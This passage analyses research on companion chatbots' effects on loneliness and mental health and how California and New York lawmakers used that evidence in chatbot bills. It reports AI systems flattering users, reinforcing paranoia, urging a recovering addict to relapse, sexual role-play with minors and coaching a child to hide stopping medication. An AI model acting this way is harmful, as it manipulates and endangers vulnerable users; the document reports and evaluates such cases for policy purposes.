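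None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more ended up worse off on all four, and this is the finding that usually gets repeated. It is weaker evidence than a randomized result because participants decided for themselves how long to talk, and people who were already becoming lonelier may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not test whether using one at all is good or bad for people. In their first version, a March 2025 preprint, Fang and colleagues had reported some effects of the assigned conditions that the revised abstract no longer supports.

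Shi and colleagues, who include two of the trial's researchers, later reported whether the same participants said, at the start and the end, that they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal topics, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The shift was smaller with open-ended topics and negligible with non-personal ones. Because topics were assigned at random, the conversations probably caused the change. But this was a stated preference, and the participants may not have confided any less in their friends.

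Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran a larger trial that varied the chatbot's warmth. They made five versions of the same model, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked and claimed to have feelings and personal experiences. To do this they used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken one trait. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

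The warmer versions made people more attached. Compared with the colder ones, they raised both sadness at the end of conversations and the wish for future AI companionship by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. People found them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Almost a quarter of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one extra person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was one extra person for every 11.

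None of this changed participants' mental health much. The difference in emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being) between warmer and colder versions was zero to two decimal places, and the margin of error was narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. People who discussed emotional subjects finished 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed politics, a difference few would notice in themselves. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations mostly made no difference.

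A chatbot can seriously harm a few users even if a trial finds no effect on average. If it made one user in 10,000 suicidal, a trial of 2,000 people would probably include nobody it affected. Kirk and colleagues also monitored their participants' welfare throughout, as ethics rules require, and limited the conversations to minutes a day, whereas the plaintiffs in the lawsuits describe conversations that lasted for hours.

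### Evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness

Several experiments have found that chatbots can reduce loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube or doing nothing did not help. Participants underestimated how much better the chatbot would make them feel. Over a week of use, loneliness fell most on the first day and only slightly after that. *CoMPASS* (2026), a paper on how chatbots respond to users who are becoming attached, cites two other studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact. Kirk and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a chatbot may ease suicidal thoughts.

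Trials with a more demanding comparison have been less encouraging. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with an AI chatbot, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* put the drop in loneliness at around 9%. The chatbot worked no better than the journal, though the researchers had designed it to be an ideal supportive friend.

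*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people that compared a companion chatbot with word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because a conversation with a chatbot can improve someone's mood for an evening without making them less lonely a month later. Kirk and colleagues found that the warmer chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation, but in the same people the improvement shrank from week to week, and there was no benefit in the measures of health at the end. The brief improvement may still be worth having for someone alone at night, and a law that cut off access would take it away.

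### Following users for a year

Longer studies lack random assignment but can detect slower changes. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, Stanford, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were heavily engaged in the first survey tended to remain so, and those heavily engaged in the second spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being.

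The links were weak. Chatbot use that was one standard deviation more intensive at the start was associated, through continued heavy use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Early use had no significant direct link to later well-being. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, and they may have fared differently. The researchers also measured final chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time. They favor the explanation that chatbots displace human company, but the figures would look the same if people had lost touch with friends for some other reason.

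*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a second year-long study, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries and found some evidence that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The authors call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. If both effects are real, some lonely people turn to a chatbot and become a little lonelier. That harm would be modest on average but might matter more for the heaviest users.

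### What little is known about minors

None of these trials included children. Ethics boards would probably refuse an experiment that gave a 13-year-old a romantic chatbot. Most of the evidence on minors comes from surveys taken at a single point in time.

In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 54% of children who used AI every day felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of those who used it less often or never. Common Sense Media suggests that lonely children may be looking to AI for support, or that relying on it too much may be displacing healthier ways of coping. The survey counted every kind of AI, including homework tools and search summaries, so the pattern may have little to do with companionship. A more direct finding is that 17% of the children who used chatbots had seen something from one that they felt was not OK or not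 meant for their age. Only a third of those children had told a trusted adult.

Adolescents may well differ from the adults in the trials. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of how adolescents respond to chatbots that talk like a friend, found that the style appealed especially to the socially and emotionally vulnerable. This makes the surveys harder to interpret, because chatbots that attract unhappy teenagers will have unhappy users even if they cause no harm. A chatbot's worst replies are also more likely to reach a teenager who is already in trouble, and any resulting harm would barely show in an average over all users.

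## What lawmakers cited as evidence

The committee analyses that California's legislators received before voting on chatbot bills cite little of the research described above. One staff member usually writes each analysis. Most of the footnotes on deaths and violence cite news stories or lawyers' press releases, many of which trace back to the same few lawsuits. Much of the other evidence came from parents, an advocacy group that sponsored one of the bills, and 42 attorneys general.

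### The papers of 2025

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on April 8, stated that "many studies and reports" point to the addictive nature of companion chatbots, but it cited no study of addiction. Its six sources on harm were four news stories about either Sewell Setzer's death or the Texas family's suit, an essay in *MIT Technology Review*, and OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o. In the safety report, OpenAI described testers who seemed to be forming a bond with the model, called these instances apparently benign, and recommended studying longer use.

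According to the essay, its analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations found sexual role-play to be the second most popular use. Senate Judiciary Committee staff reprinted that claim in *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) that July and in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) the following April, when the claim was twenty months old.

The AB 1064 paper reuses all six sources, in almost the same words, for a much stricter bill. SB 243 would have required reminders, a crisis protocol and limits on features that encourage heavy use. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably cause a harmful attachment, among other things. None of the shared evidence helped legislators choose between the two bills.

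The Assembly's staff drew on a wider range of sources, of uneven quality. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) relies on Demandsage, a website that compiles business statistics, for its figures on Character.AI's audience: more than 20 million users and an average of about two hours a day. A legislator could not tell from the footnote who had measured these figures or how, though they may well be right. Staff also took MIT Media Lab survey results from a *Scientific American* article and used a Futurism story about a woman with schizophrenia who stopped taking her medication.

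The same paper quotes a chatbot urging a recovering addict to take drugs again. The footnote gives only the title of a research paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The title indicates that the study examined what happens when developers train a model to win users' approval. The reply is good evidence of what that kind of training can do, but it may not have come from a commercial product.

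Some claims grew stronger as they passed from one document to another. Assembly staff accurately quoted the message in the Texas case, which expressed no surprise at children who kill their parents. Later in the same document, they printed a letter from Transparency Coalition.AI, a supporter of the bill, that referred to "a teen trying to kill his parents". The passage staff quoted contained no such allegation. *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), the September summary for the final votes, repeated both the letter and the Demandsage figures. Staff had also added a sentence on Adam Raine's case, stating as fact that ChatGPT had coached a teenager to take his own life. The footnote cites a *New York Times* story published the day Raine's parents sued.

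### Sorting the footnotes on SB 1119

The July 1, 2026 analysis of SB 1119, by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, is longer and better sourced than the papers of 2025. Of its 59 footnotes, 28 (numbers 8 to 35) concern harmful behaviour by chatbots or its effects on users. The others cover the technology, companies' safeguards, law and other bills. The table's second column counts every footnote, including repeat citations, and the third counts each work once.

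| Type of source | Footnotes | Separate works | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| News story | 7 | 7 | Psychosis, a suicide, violence |
| Court complaint | 0 | 0 | None |
| Law-firm press release | 2 | 1 | Two suicides |
| Newsletter | 2 | 1 | Adam Raine's case |
| Preprint | 6 | 3 | Sycophancy, attachment, delusions |
| Peer-reviewed paper | 3 | 1 | Sycophancy |
| Official letter or report | 8 | 2 | Conversations with children, overuse |
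| Total | 28 | 15 | |

All eight footnotes in what looks like the largest category, official documents, refer to the attorneys general's letter or to a report by Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison. In the passage staff quoted, Ellison relied partly on "investigations by journalists and clinicians" for the finding that chatbots' replies are unreliable. He also acknowledged that several studies had found benefits overall.

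The only peer-reviewed paper lawmakers cited is Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. It found that AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to take responsibility in a quarrel or to reconcile. These findings directly support regulating flattery, but they aren't evidence about whether a chatbot can cause psychosis or suicide.

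Staff cited weaker sources for the more serious harms. In the first fifteen of the 28 footnotes, on sycophancy and attachment, they cited the *Science* paper and two of the preprints. In the other thirteen, on psychosis, suicide and violence, the only research paper they cited was a preprint. For the Tumbler Ridge shooting, they gave an article's title and the word "supra", which refers to an earlier footnote, but there is no earlier footnote for that article.

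Staff also quoted a long passage on why people value companion chatbots and printed the opponents' arguments at length. But they did not cite the two large randomized trials, by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, though both had been public since 2025. A legislator reading the staff paper would not have learned that researchers had tested whether chatbots harm users' mental health and had mostly found small effects or none.

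### Adam Raine's last conversation

The SB 1119 paper includes an exchange between Adam Raine and ChatGPT shortly before his death. Staff attributed it to his parents' complaint, but their footnote cites an issue of Luiza Jarovsky's online publication, *Luiza's Newsletter*, dated two days after the parents sued. The complaint was a public document, and the news site 404 Media had named it as the source of the conversations in its report on the suit.

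Quoting the conversation through a newsletter probably changed the wording little, and OpenAI has mostly not disputed it. But the footnote makes it harder to see that the family's lawyers chose the excerpt from months of conversation. The version in the committee's paper contains several further cuts, marked by ellipses. Staff also left out OpenAI's formal answer, which the company had filed seven months earlier.

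### "Chatbot psychosis"

Staff put this phrase in quotation marks and based most of the discussion on a *Wall Street Journal* article of December 27, 2025. Schechner and Jargon's *AI chatbots linked to psychosis, say doctors* (2025), an excerpt from that article in the Indian newspaper *Mint*, reported that psychiatrists increasingly agreed that chatbots "might be linked" to cases of psychosis. Over nine months, the doctors had seen dozens of such patients or reviewed their files.

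The committee's summary states that a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, had treated 15 of these patients. The psychiatrist, Keith Sakata, had treated twelve in hospital and three in an outpatient clinic. He had first mentioned the hospital cases on social media in August 2025, writing that he had seen a dozen people hospitalised, according to the AHCJ's *Health Journalism Glossary*, a reference for health reporters. His post became a news story and then part of a longer one, before the committee included the count in what it called "preliminary statistics".

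Staff said those statistics were "trending in a troubling direction", but none of the figures they gave shows a trend, which would require counting the same thing at least twice. They cited one doctor's patients, OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 affected users in a single week, and several lawsuits. The article that Slashdot reproduced said that most users do not develop mental health problems and that the 560,000 people were 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but staff omitted both points.

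Staff kept the most important qualification, that experts stop short of saying chatbots cause psychosis. Sakata said the technology might not introduce a delusion but reflects it back to the person. His UCSF colleague Karthik Sarma, quoted in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, called the question of cause a "chicken and egg" problem. Sarma and a colleague had also described a patient with no history of psychosis in what was probably the first clinical case of its kind in a peer-reviewed journal. One case proves little, but doctors had at least examined the patient.

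### The feedback loop

To explain how a chatbot might make someone delusional, staff quoted *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by psychiatrists and AI researchers. Folie à deux is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. *Technological folie à deux* describes a feedback loop in which a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more certain and writes messages that push the chatbot further in the same direction. This fits how language models work, since the whole conversation so far shapes the next reply.

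Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea by simulation. They ran 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, with one copy of a small OpenAI model playing the user and another playing the chatbot. They instructed the simulated users to be more or less paranoid and gave each chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that encourages paranoia to one that asks questions. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But no human took part, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia. The experiment shows that this loop can continue once it has started, but it didn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot would start it with a real person.

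The Oxford-led paper cites the trial by Fang and colleagues and a related OpenAI study as evidence of harm to real people. Both linked heavy use to loneliness and dependence. For cases of suicide, attempted murder and delusion, the paper relies on three news stories, a Reddit discussion and impressions that two of its authors formed in their own clinics. One of the news stories is *The Guardian*'s report on Megan Garcia's lawsuit in the Setzer case. A legislator could easily have counted the paper and the Setzer case as separate evidence, even though the paper drew partly on the case.

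Staff also cited an old version of the paper. Dohnány and colleagues had published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature Mental Health* on March 10, 2026, almost four months before the committee met. Staff quoted a warning that the risk is unlikely to be temporary, but that passage is missing from the main text of the revised paper. In the revision, Dohnány and colleagues instead describe many aspects of their proposal as "speculative" and say that nobody knows how common the feedback loop is.

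### Parents and Padilla's letter

Legislators also heard from the families. Senator Padilla wrote in a letter to colleagues that Megan Garcia had appeared with him twice in 2025 in support of SB 243 (California State Senate, 2025). Parents can describe things that chat logs don't contain, such as how a child behaved before and after he began using an app. But legislators had no comparable way to hear from families whose children had used the same app without trouble.

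Padilla dated the letter August 27, 2025, the day after the Raines sued. He used Adam's death to argue that SB 243 should continue to cover general-purpose assistants, which the technology industry wanted excluded. In July, staff had answered that people do form strong attachments to assistants, citing mainly a newspaper profile of a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. Seven weeks later, Padilla could cite a far graver case. A single authentic case is good evidence here because the question was whether a general-purpose assistant could become a companion at all.

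The strongest evidence in Padilla's letter is OpenAI's acknowledgement that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become "less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI has little reason to invent a defect in its own product, and the statement describes a general weakness, which a family's chat log could not establish.

Three weeks later, on September 16, 2025, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing on harm from chatbots and heard much the same evidence. Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe described what had happened to their children. The other two witnesses were Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist from the American Psychological Association, and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which was then sponsoring AB 1064 in California.

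### Tests by the sponsor of a bill

Common Sense Media gave lawmakers evidence from deliberate testing, which the lawsuits could not provide. Its testers worked with researchers from a Stanford laboratory, posing as teenagers on Character.AI, Replika and Nomi and bringing up subjects such as sex, self-harm and drugs. They had little trouble getting sexual role-play and dangerous advice, and the organisation concluded that nobody under 18 should use such products. It also assessed Meta's chatbot.

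In its fact sheet on AB 1064, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids*, Common Sense Media told legislators that the bots "easily produce harmful sexual content", stereotypes and advice that could threaten a child's life. Tests like these have advantages over a complaint. The testers know what they typed and can choose the age they claim to be, and a company or a critic can repeat the conversation. If a chatbot starts a sexual role-play with someone who has said she is 14, the operator's protections have failed, whatever her real age.

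Testers who try to elicit bad replies cannot measure how often teenagers receive them. To do that, researchers would need a random sample of teenagers' real conversations, which only the companies have. A tester may also keep going after a child would have stopped, or end a conversation that a distressed child would have continued for hours. Because a chatbot's replies vary by chance, the number of attempts a tester made matters as much as the worst reply.

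The organisation's role as sponsor is another reason for care. Most of the resources that the fact sheet recommends to legislative staff are the organisation's own: the risk assessments, its survey of teenagers and an opinion article by its chief executive. The fact sheet also recommends a summary of polling on Californians' views on AI safety. It reports that about a third of users had "negative experiences", a category that includes choosing to confide serious matters in AI instead of people. Some parents would agree that this is negative, though a teenager with nobody else to tell might not.

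The tests may still have been accurate. Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, which supports part of what the testers found. But to learn how common the failures were, or whether a company had fixed them, legislators needed someone who wasn't promoting a bill to repeat the tests.

### The attorneys general's letter

On December 9, 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the main chatbot companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character.AI. They called sycophantic and delusional replies "dark patterns", a consumer law term for designs that undermine people's ability to choose freely. They also listed ten kinds of conversation with children. In one, a chatbot playing a 21-year-old tried to persuade a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for sex. In another, a chatbot told a child to stop taking psychiatric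 medication and explained how to hide this from the parents.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2026 analysis quotes the letter more fully and shows that these examples are conversations that parents "have publicly reported", not findings from investigations. The letter also refers to "child-registered accounts", which would include accounts opened by adult testers. The attorneys general wrote that such conversations were more widespread than they had imagined, but the passages that staff quoted contain no count.

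The letter ends with sixteen requests. Assembly staff printed all of them and put in bold those that SB 1119 would put into effect. The attorneys general asked companies to test models for sycophancy before release, submit to outside audits, keep a public log of incidents, notify users who had seen harmful replies, and separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue. These ideas are reasonable, and several resemble practices in other industries, but the letter shows only that 42 officials from both parties wanted them, not that any of them would make a chatbot safer.

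### Early warnings and detailed rules

Legislatures do not have to wait for the proof a court would demand, and there is a good case for acting on evidence as thin as this. A suicide cannot be undone, and only a trial with hundreds of thousands of teenagers could detect even a doubling of the suicide rate. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, Sakata compares chatbots to cigarettes, which do not give every smoker cancer but do raise the risk. The comparison explains how a product can be dangerous even if most users are fine, but it depends on the disputed claim that chatbots raise the risk of psychosis. Epidemiologists had measured the difference between smokers and non-smokers before governments required warnings on packets, and nobody has yet done this for chatbots and psychosis.

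How much evidence a rule needs depends on what it does. The Assembly's staff argued that SB 1119 mostly targeted content that would probably expose a human adult to prosecution or a lawsuit for saying it to a child. That argument rests on existing moral and legal standards, so it doesn't depend on how often chatbots produce such content. A requirement to refer suicidal users to a crisis line is similarly easy to defend because it costs little.

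In October 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message, he referred to "a handful of disturbing instances" that society had a responsibility to address. He thought these instances justified SB 243 but not the restrictions in AB 1064, which he considered so broad that they might keep minors off chatbots altogether.

Opponents had the better argument on rules that restrict ordinary use. In April 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to SB 243's original limits on features that encourage engagement. The group wrote that it was not clear that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting everyone, especially adults. Staff printed the objection but had no measurement to answer it with.

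The lack of supporting evidence is clearest where a bill sets specific numbers. The version of SB 1119 before the Assembly committee in July 2026 limited children by default to one hour per conversation and two hours a day in total. None of the 28 footnotes on harm supports a limit of one hour over half an hour or three hours. The published trials would not have helped much, since Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues kept conversations to about five or ten minutes a day. Several of the cases in the committee's list involved very long conversations, which is a reason to set some limit. But one of the longest, a four-hour exchange, was with a 23-year-old, whom a limit for children would not have protected.

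TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, also objected to the timing. Operators would not have to send California their first annual reports under SB 243 until July 2027, so there was "no empirical record" of whether that law worked. This is true, but waiting for the reports would not have shown whether it did. They will contain the number of times an operator referred users to crisis services and a description of its procedures, but not what happened to those users afterwards. More useful evidence could come from another part of the July version of SB 1119, which would have given researchers access to anonymised audit data and required operators to study how children used their products.

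## How the California and New York bills changed before signature

Legislators rewrote each of these bills under pressure from companies, advocates and, in California, the governor's office. California's first law lost its independent audits and its limits on features that keep people talking. Governor Newsom then vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. Much of what was dropped in 2025 returned the next year in the two states' second laws.

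### What SB 243 lost

The July 2025 text of SB 243, summarised in *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)*, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging heavier use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. Operators would have had to tell users of all ages that the chatbot was not human at the start of every conversation and at least every three hours after that. Independent auditors would have checked each platform regularly. Operators would also have had to report to the state each year how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot brought up suicide.

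By September the bill no longer included the audits or the duty to curb engagement. The final text requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, and reminders every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors. The annual reports will count referrals to crisis services but not how often a chatbot raised the subject of suicide. The Senate Rules Committee acknowledged in *SB 243* (2025) that the changes "significantly narrow" the bill. Padilla kept the coverage of general-purpose assistants and the right of injured users to sue, both of which the industry had opposed.

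TechNet and other trade groups had asked for most of the cuts. They argued that an assistant such as ChatGPT does not need to keep reminding people that it is software, and that audits would add cost without making anyone much safer. TechNet later objected to audits in SB 1119, writing that legislators had removed them from SB 243 after "industry engagement". *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that, according to two people briefed on the talks, legislators made the recent amendments in consultation with the governor's office. Padilla confirmed that he had worked closely with Newsom's staff.

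The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the engagement rule on free-speech grounds. It argued that courts would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Senate staff still printed this argument in September, after legislators had deleted the rule.

Several technology groups then came to prefer the weakened SB 243 to AB 1064. But days before the final vote, three child-safety groups withdrew their support for SB 243: Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics. In a letter that Lima-Strong obtained, the pediatricians warned that the weakened bill could give families a false sense of security and set a bad precedent for other states. Padilla replied that no protection exists until a legislature passes a bill and a governor signs it.

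The pediatricians were right to single out the audits. Most adults already know that ChatGPT is a machine, so they lost little when lawmakers dropped the universal notices. But without an audit, nobody outside a chatbot company checks whether its crisis protocol works.

Both sides lobbied heavily, though industry spent more. Lima-Strong found that TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by companies including Google, Apple and Amazon, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025. Common Sense Media reported just over $94,000. These totals cover many bills and leave out the summer, when lobbying on these two bills was probably heaviest.

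### AB 1064 and the veto

AB 1064 originally covered a range of AI products for children, restricted the use of children's data in training and protected whistleblowers. Amendments on September 5, 2025 removed all of that and left a single prohibition on certain companion chatbots, according to the Senate floor analysis *AB 1064* (2025).

Under the final text, an operator could not offer a child a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

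- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a qualified professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- having erotic or sexually explicit conversations
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
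- putting engagement ahead of these safeguards

This test depends on what a chatbot could do, no matter how hard the operator has tried to prevent it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so developers can make harmful replies very rare but can seldom rule them out. An operator with millions of young users can foresee that some will eventually get one, so almost no chatbot would pass on a strict reading. A more lenient court might have asked only whether competent testing would have revealed the problem, but operators would have had to risk penalties and lawsuits to find out.

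A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gave examples of the difficulty. Weight-loss tips that are harmless to most teenagers could reinforce an eating disorder that the chatbot has no information about. A seven-year-old might ask whether Santa is real, and another child might ask whether a sick parent will die. The coalition predicted that companies would avoid the legal risk by barring everyone under 18.

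CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), a letter about the earlier, broader text, also pointed out that the Supreme Court had struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Its economic argument was much weaker because it assumed that a bill about children would deprive California of nearly all the economic growth that forecasters expect from AI. On that assumption, the letter warned that the state could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue, or 1% to 15% of its total.

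The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argued that companies should make companion chatbots safe by design before releasing them to children. Supporters said that companies had chosen to simulate affection and intimacy, so they could not treat the results as accidents. This argument is strongest for sexual role-play and encouragement of suicide, which no child needs from a chatbot, and weaker for validation, because comforting a child sometimes means not correcting her.

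Legislators passed the bill by 60 votes to 8 in the Assembly and 31 to 6 in the Senate. Both votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but Newsom's veto stood. He feared an unintended ban, and he also argued that adolescents must learn how AI works and how to judge its output for bias and misinformation, which they cannot do if the state keeps them away from it. The Assembly's summary of the vetoed bill reproduces this argument. Newsom called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent" and promised to work on a new bill in 2026.

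Newsom's concern about the test was reasonable. Character.AI announced its ban on minors later that month, so excluding minors was a realistic response to legal risk. But his objection applied much less to the list of forbidden behaviour. Legislators could keep most of that list if they set a standard operators could meet.

### The ballot measure

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media joined with OpenAI, which Adam Raine's parents were suing, to propose a ballot measure on chatbots and children. In California, supporters who collect enough signatures can put a law directly to the voters. The legislature usually cannot amend such a law without another public vote, so any loophole would be hard to close.

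The measure covered age assurance, risk assessments, harmful content, privacy, audits and enforcement. A coalition of child-safety, civil society and technology policy groups opposed both its contents and the way its backers had proposed it. The coalition titled its March 18 open letter *Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California*. Children Now, an advocacy group, wrote that the measure had "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement.

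Business groups also preferred to work through the legislature. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April letter seeking changes to the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies welcomed a process in which everyone affected could take part. By April 21, OpenAI and Common Sense Media had paused their campaign but kept the campaign committee open, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). In July, the Assembly committee's staff said the effort had halted.

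The proposal still influenced the law. Staff wrote that SB 1119 and AB 2023, a parallel Assembly bill, were both meant to build on its framework. OpenAI therefore helped outline a law it later endorsed, although legislators spent months changing the details.

### SB 1119 between June and September

The table compares the June 25, 2026 version of SB 1119, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, with the signed version.

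| Subject | June text | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Default time limits for children | One hour per conversation, two hours a day | One hour per session, two hours a day |
| Push notifications | Off during certain hours by default | Off at all times by default |
| Alerts to parents with linked accounts | Within 12 hours, if there is a substantial risk of a covered harm | As soon as practicable, for a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm; the operator may offer a direct link to a crisis line instead |
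| Conversation history | Deleted within 48 hours by default | No deadline for deletion; memory across conversations off by default, with exceptions from age 16 |
| Flattery | Ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies | Reasonable measures against disproportionate praise or flattery |
| Romantic interest in a child | Not listed | Reasonable measures to prevent it |
| Risk assessments | Every year | Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot |
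| Independent audits | Every year | Generally every two years, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots |
| Researchers' access to audit data | Yes | No |
| Punitive damages | Expressly allowed | Not mentioned |

The time limits remained despite a strong objection from TechNet, which pointed out that a 17-year-old using an assistant for schoolwork would face the same limits as someone using a chatbot for companionship. The rule is more tolerable because a parent with a linked account can change the limits, but a teenager without a linked parent account cannot change them.

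The alerts to parents changed most. The deadline for sending them fell from 24 hours in the April version to 12 in the June version. The June version also required alerts for any "covered harm", a term that included financial loss and serious invasions of privacy. Such a broad requirement could have led to many false alarms and discouraged teenagers from confiding in a chatbot about problems at home. The signed law requires alerts only in emergencies and does not allow an alert that would put the child at risk of serious harm.

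Lecher reported that operators would have to alert parents if a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm. The signed text lets operators choose instead to give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line, without telling the parents. Operators must try to notify a parent once they know that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

SB 1119 restored most of AB 1064's list of chatbot behaviour but changed the legal duty. The June version required measures that prevent the listed behaviour, while the signed law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent it. An operator that tests its chatbot, filters its replies and fixes failures may therefore comply even if a bad reply occasionally gets through. This change addresses Newsom's main objection to AB 1064. SB 1119 also restored the independent audits dropped from SB 243, but not SB 243's ban on unpredictable rewards.

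Both sides got some of what they asked for. Industry groups had called "sycophantic" a pejorative and subjective word and asked for a list of specific conduct instead. They had also objected to punitive damages and yearly assessments. The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition led by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, had complained about the cost of audits. The signed law exempts operators with under $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032.

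The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective had asked for wording from New York's bill, which would prohibit simulated intimacy. The final text of SB 1119 covers romantic interest, claims of a special relationship with the child, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks said the bill's authors had negotiated with interested groups for months, but she did not say who had insisted on each change. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

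Two of the changes look like mistakes. The signed law omits provisions that would have given researchers access to audit data and required risk assessments to draw on evidence from actual use. Both would have helped show whether the law's detailed rules work.

The other problem is an apparent six-month gap in some protections for minors. TechNet had complained that SB 1119 overlapped with SB 243, so legislators deleted SB 243's special duties toward known minors. They set no date for the deletion, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't begin until July 1. Between those dates, California's chatbot laws appear to require neither break reminders for minors nor measures against showing them sexual images.

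### New York takes up the vetoed approach

AB 1064's definition of a companion chatbot came from New York's first law. New York's legislators later drew on AB 1064 for S9051B, which had passed in New York by July 2026. California's committee staff described S9051B as building on the vetoed bill's language. The "B" at the end of the bill number means it was the second amended version.

New York's signed law prohibits chatbots from using about a dozen defined "unsafe AI companion features" with anyone under 18, ABC News reported. These include flattery, sexually explicit material, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions or has an actual relationship with the child. New York relies mainly on these rules, while California combines its own list of prohibitions with risk assessments, parental settings and audits.

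Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the New York law the strongest of its kind in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum was more cautious, saying that several of its categories were broad or undefined, which left it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Opponents of AB 1064 had raised a similar problem. Newsom had refused to accept the risk of such unclear limits, but Governor Hochul accepted it and gave operators only nine weeks to prepare.

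### Google and the similar state bills

In September 2026, McQue's investigation for NPR reported that Google was helping to write state chatbot laws. In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* had found signs of a coordinated effort. It compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska and found that all six resembled Oregon's law but were easier on companies.

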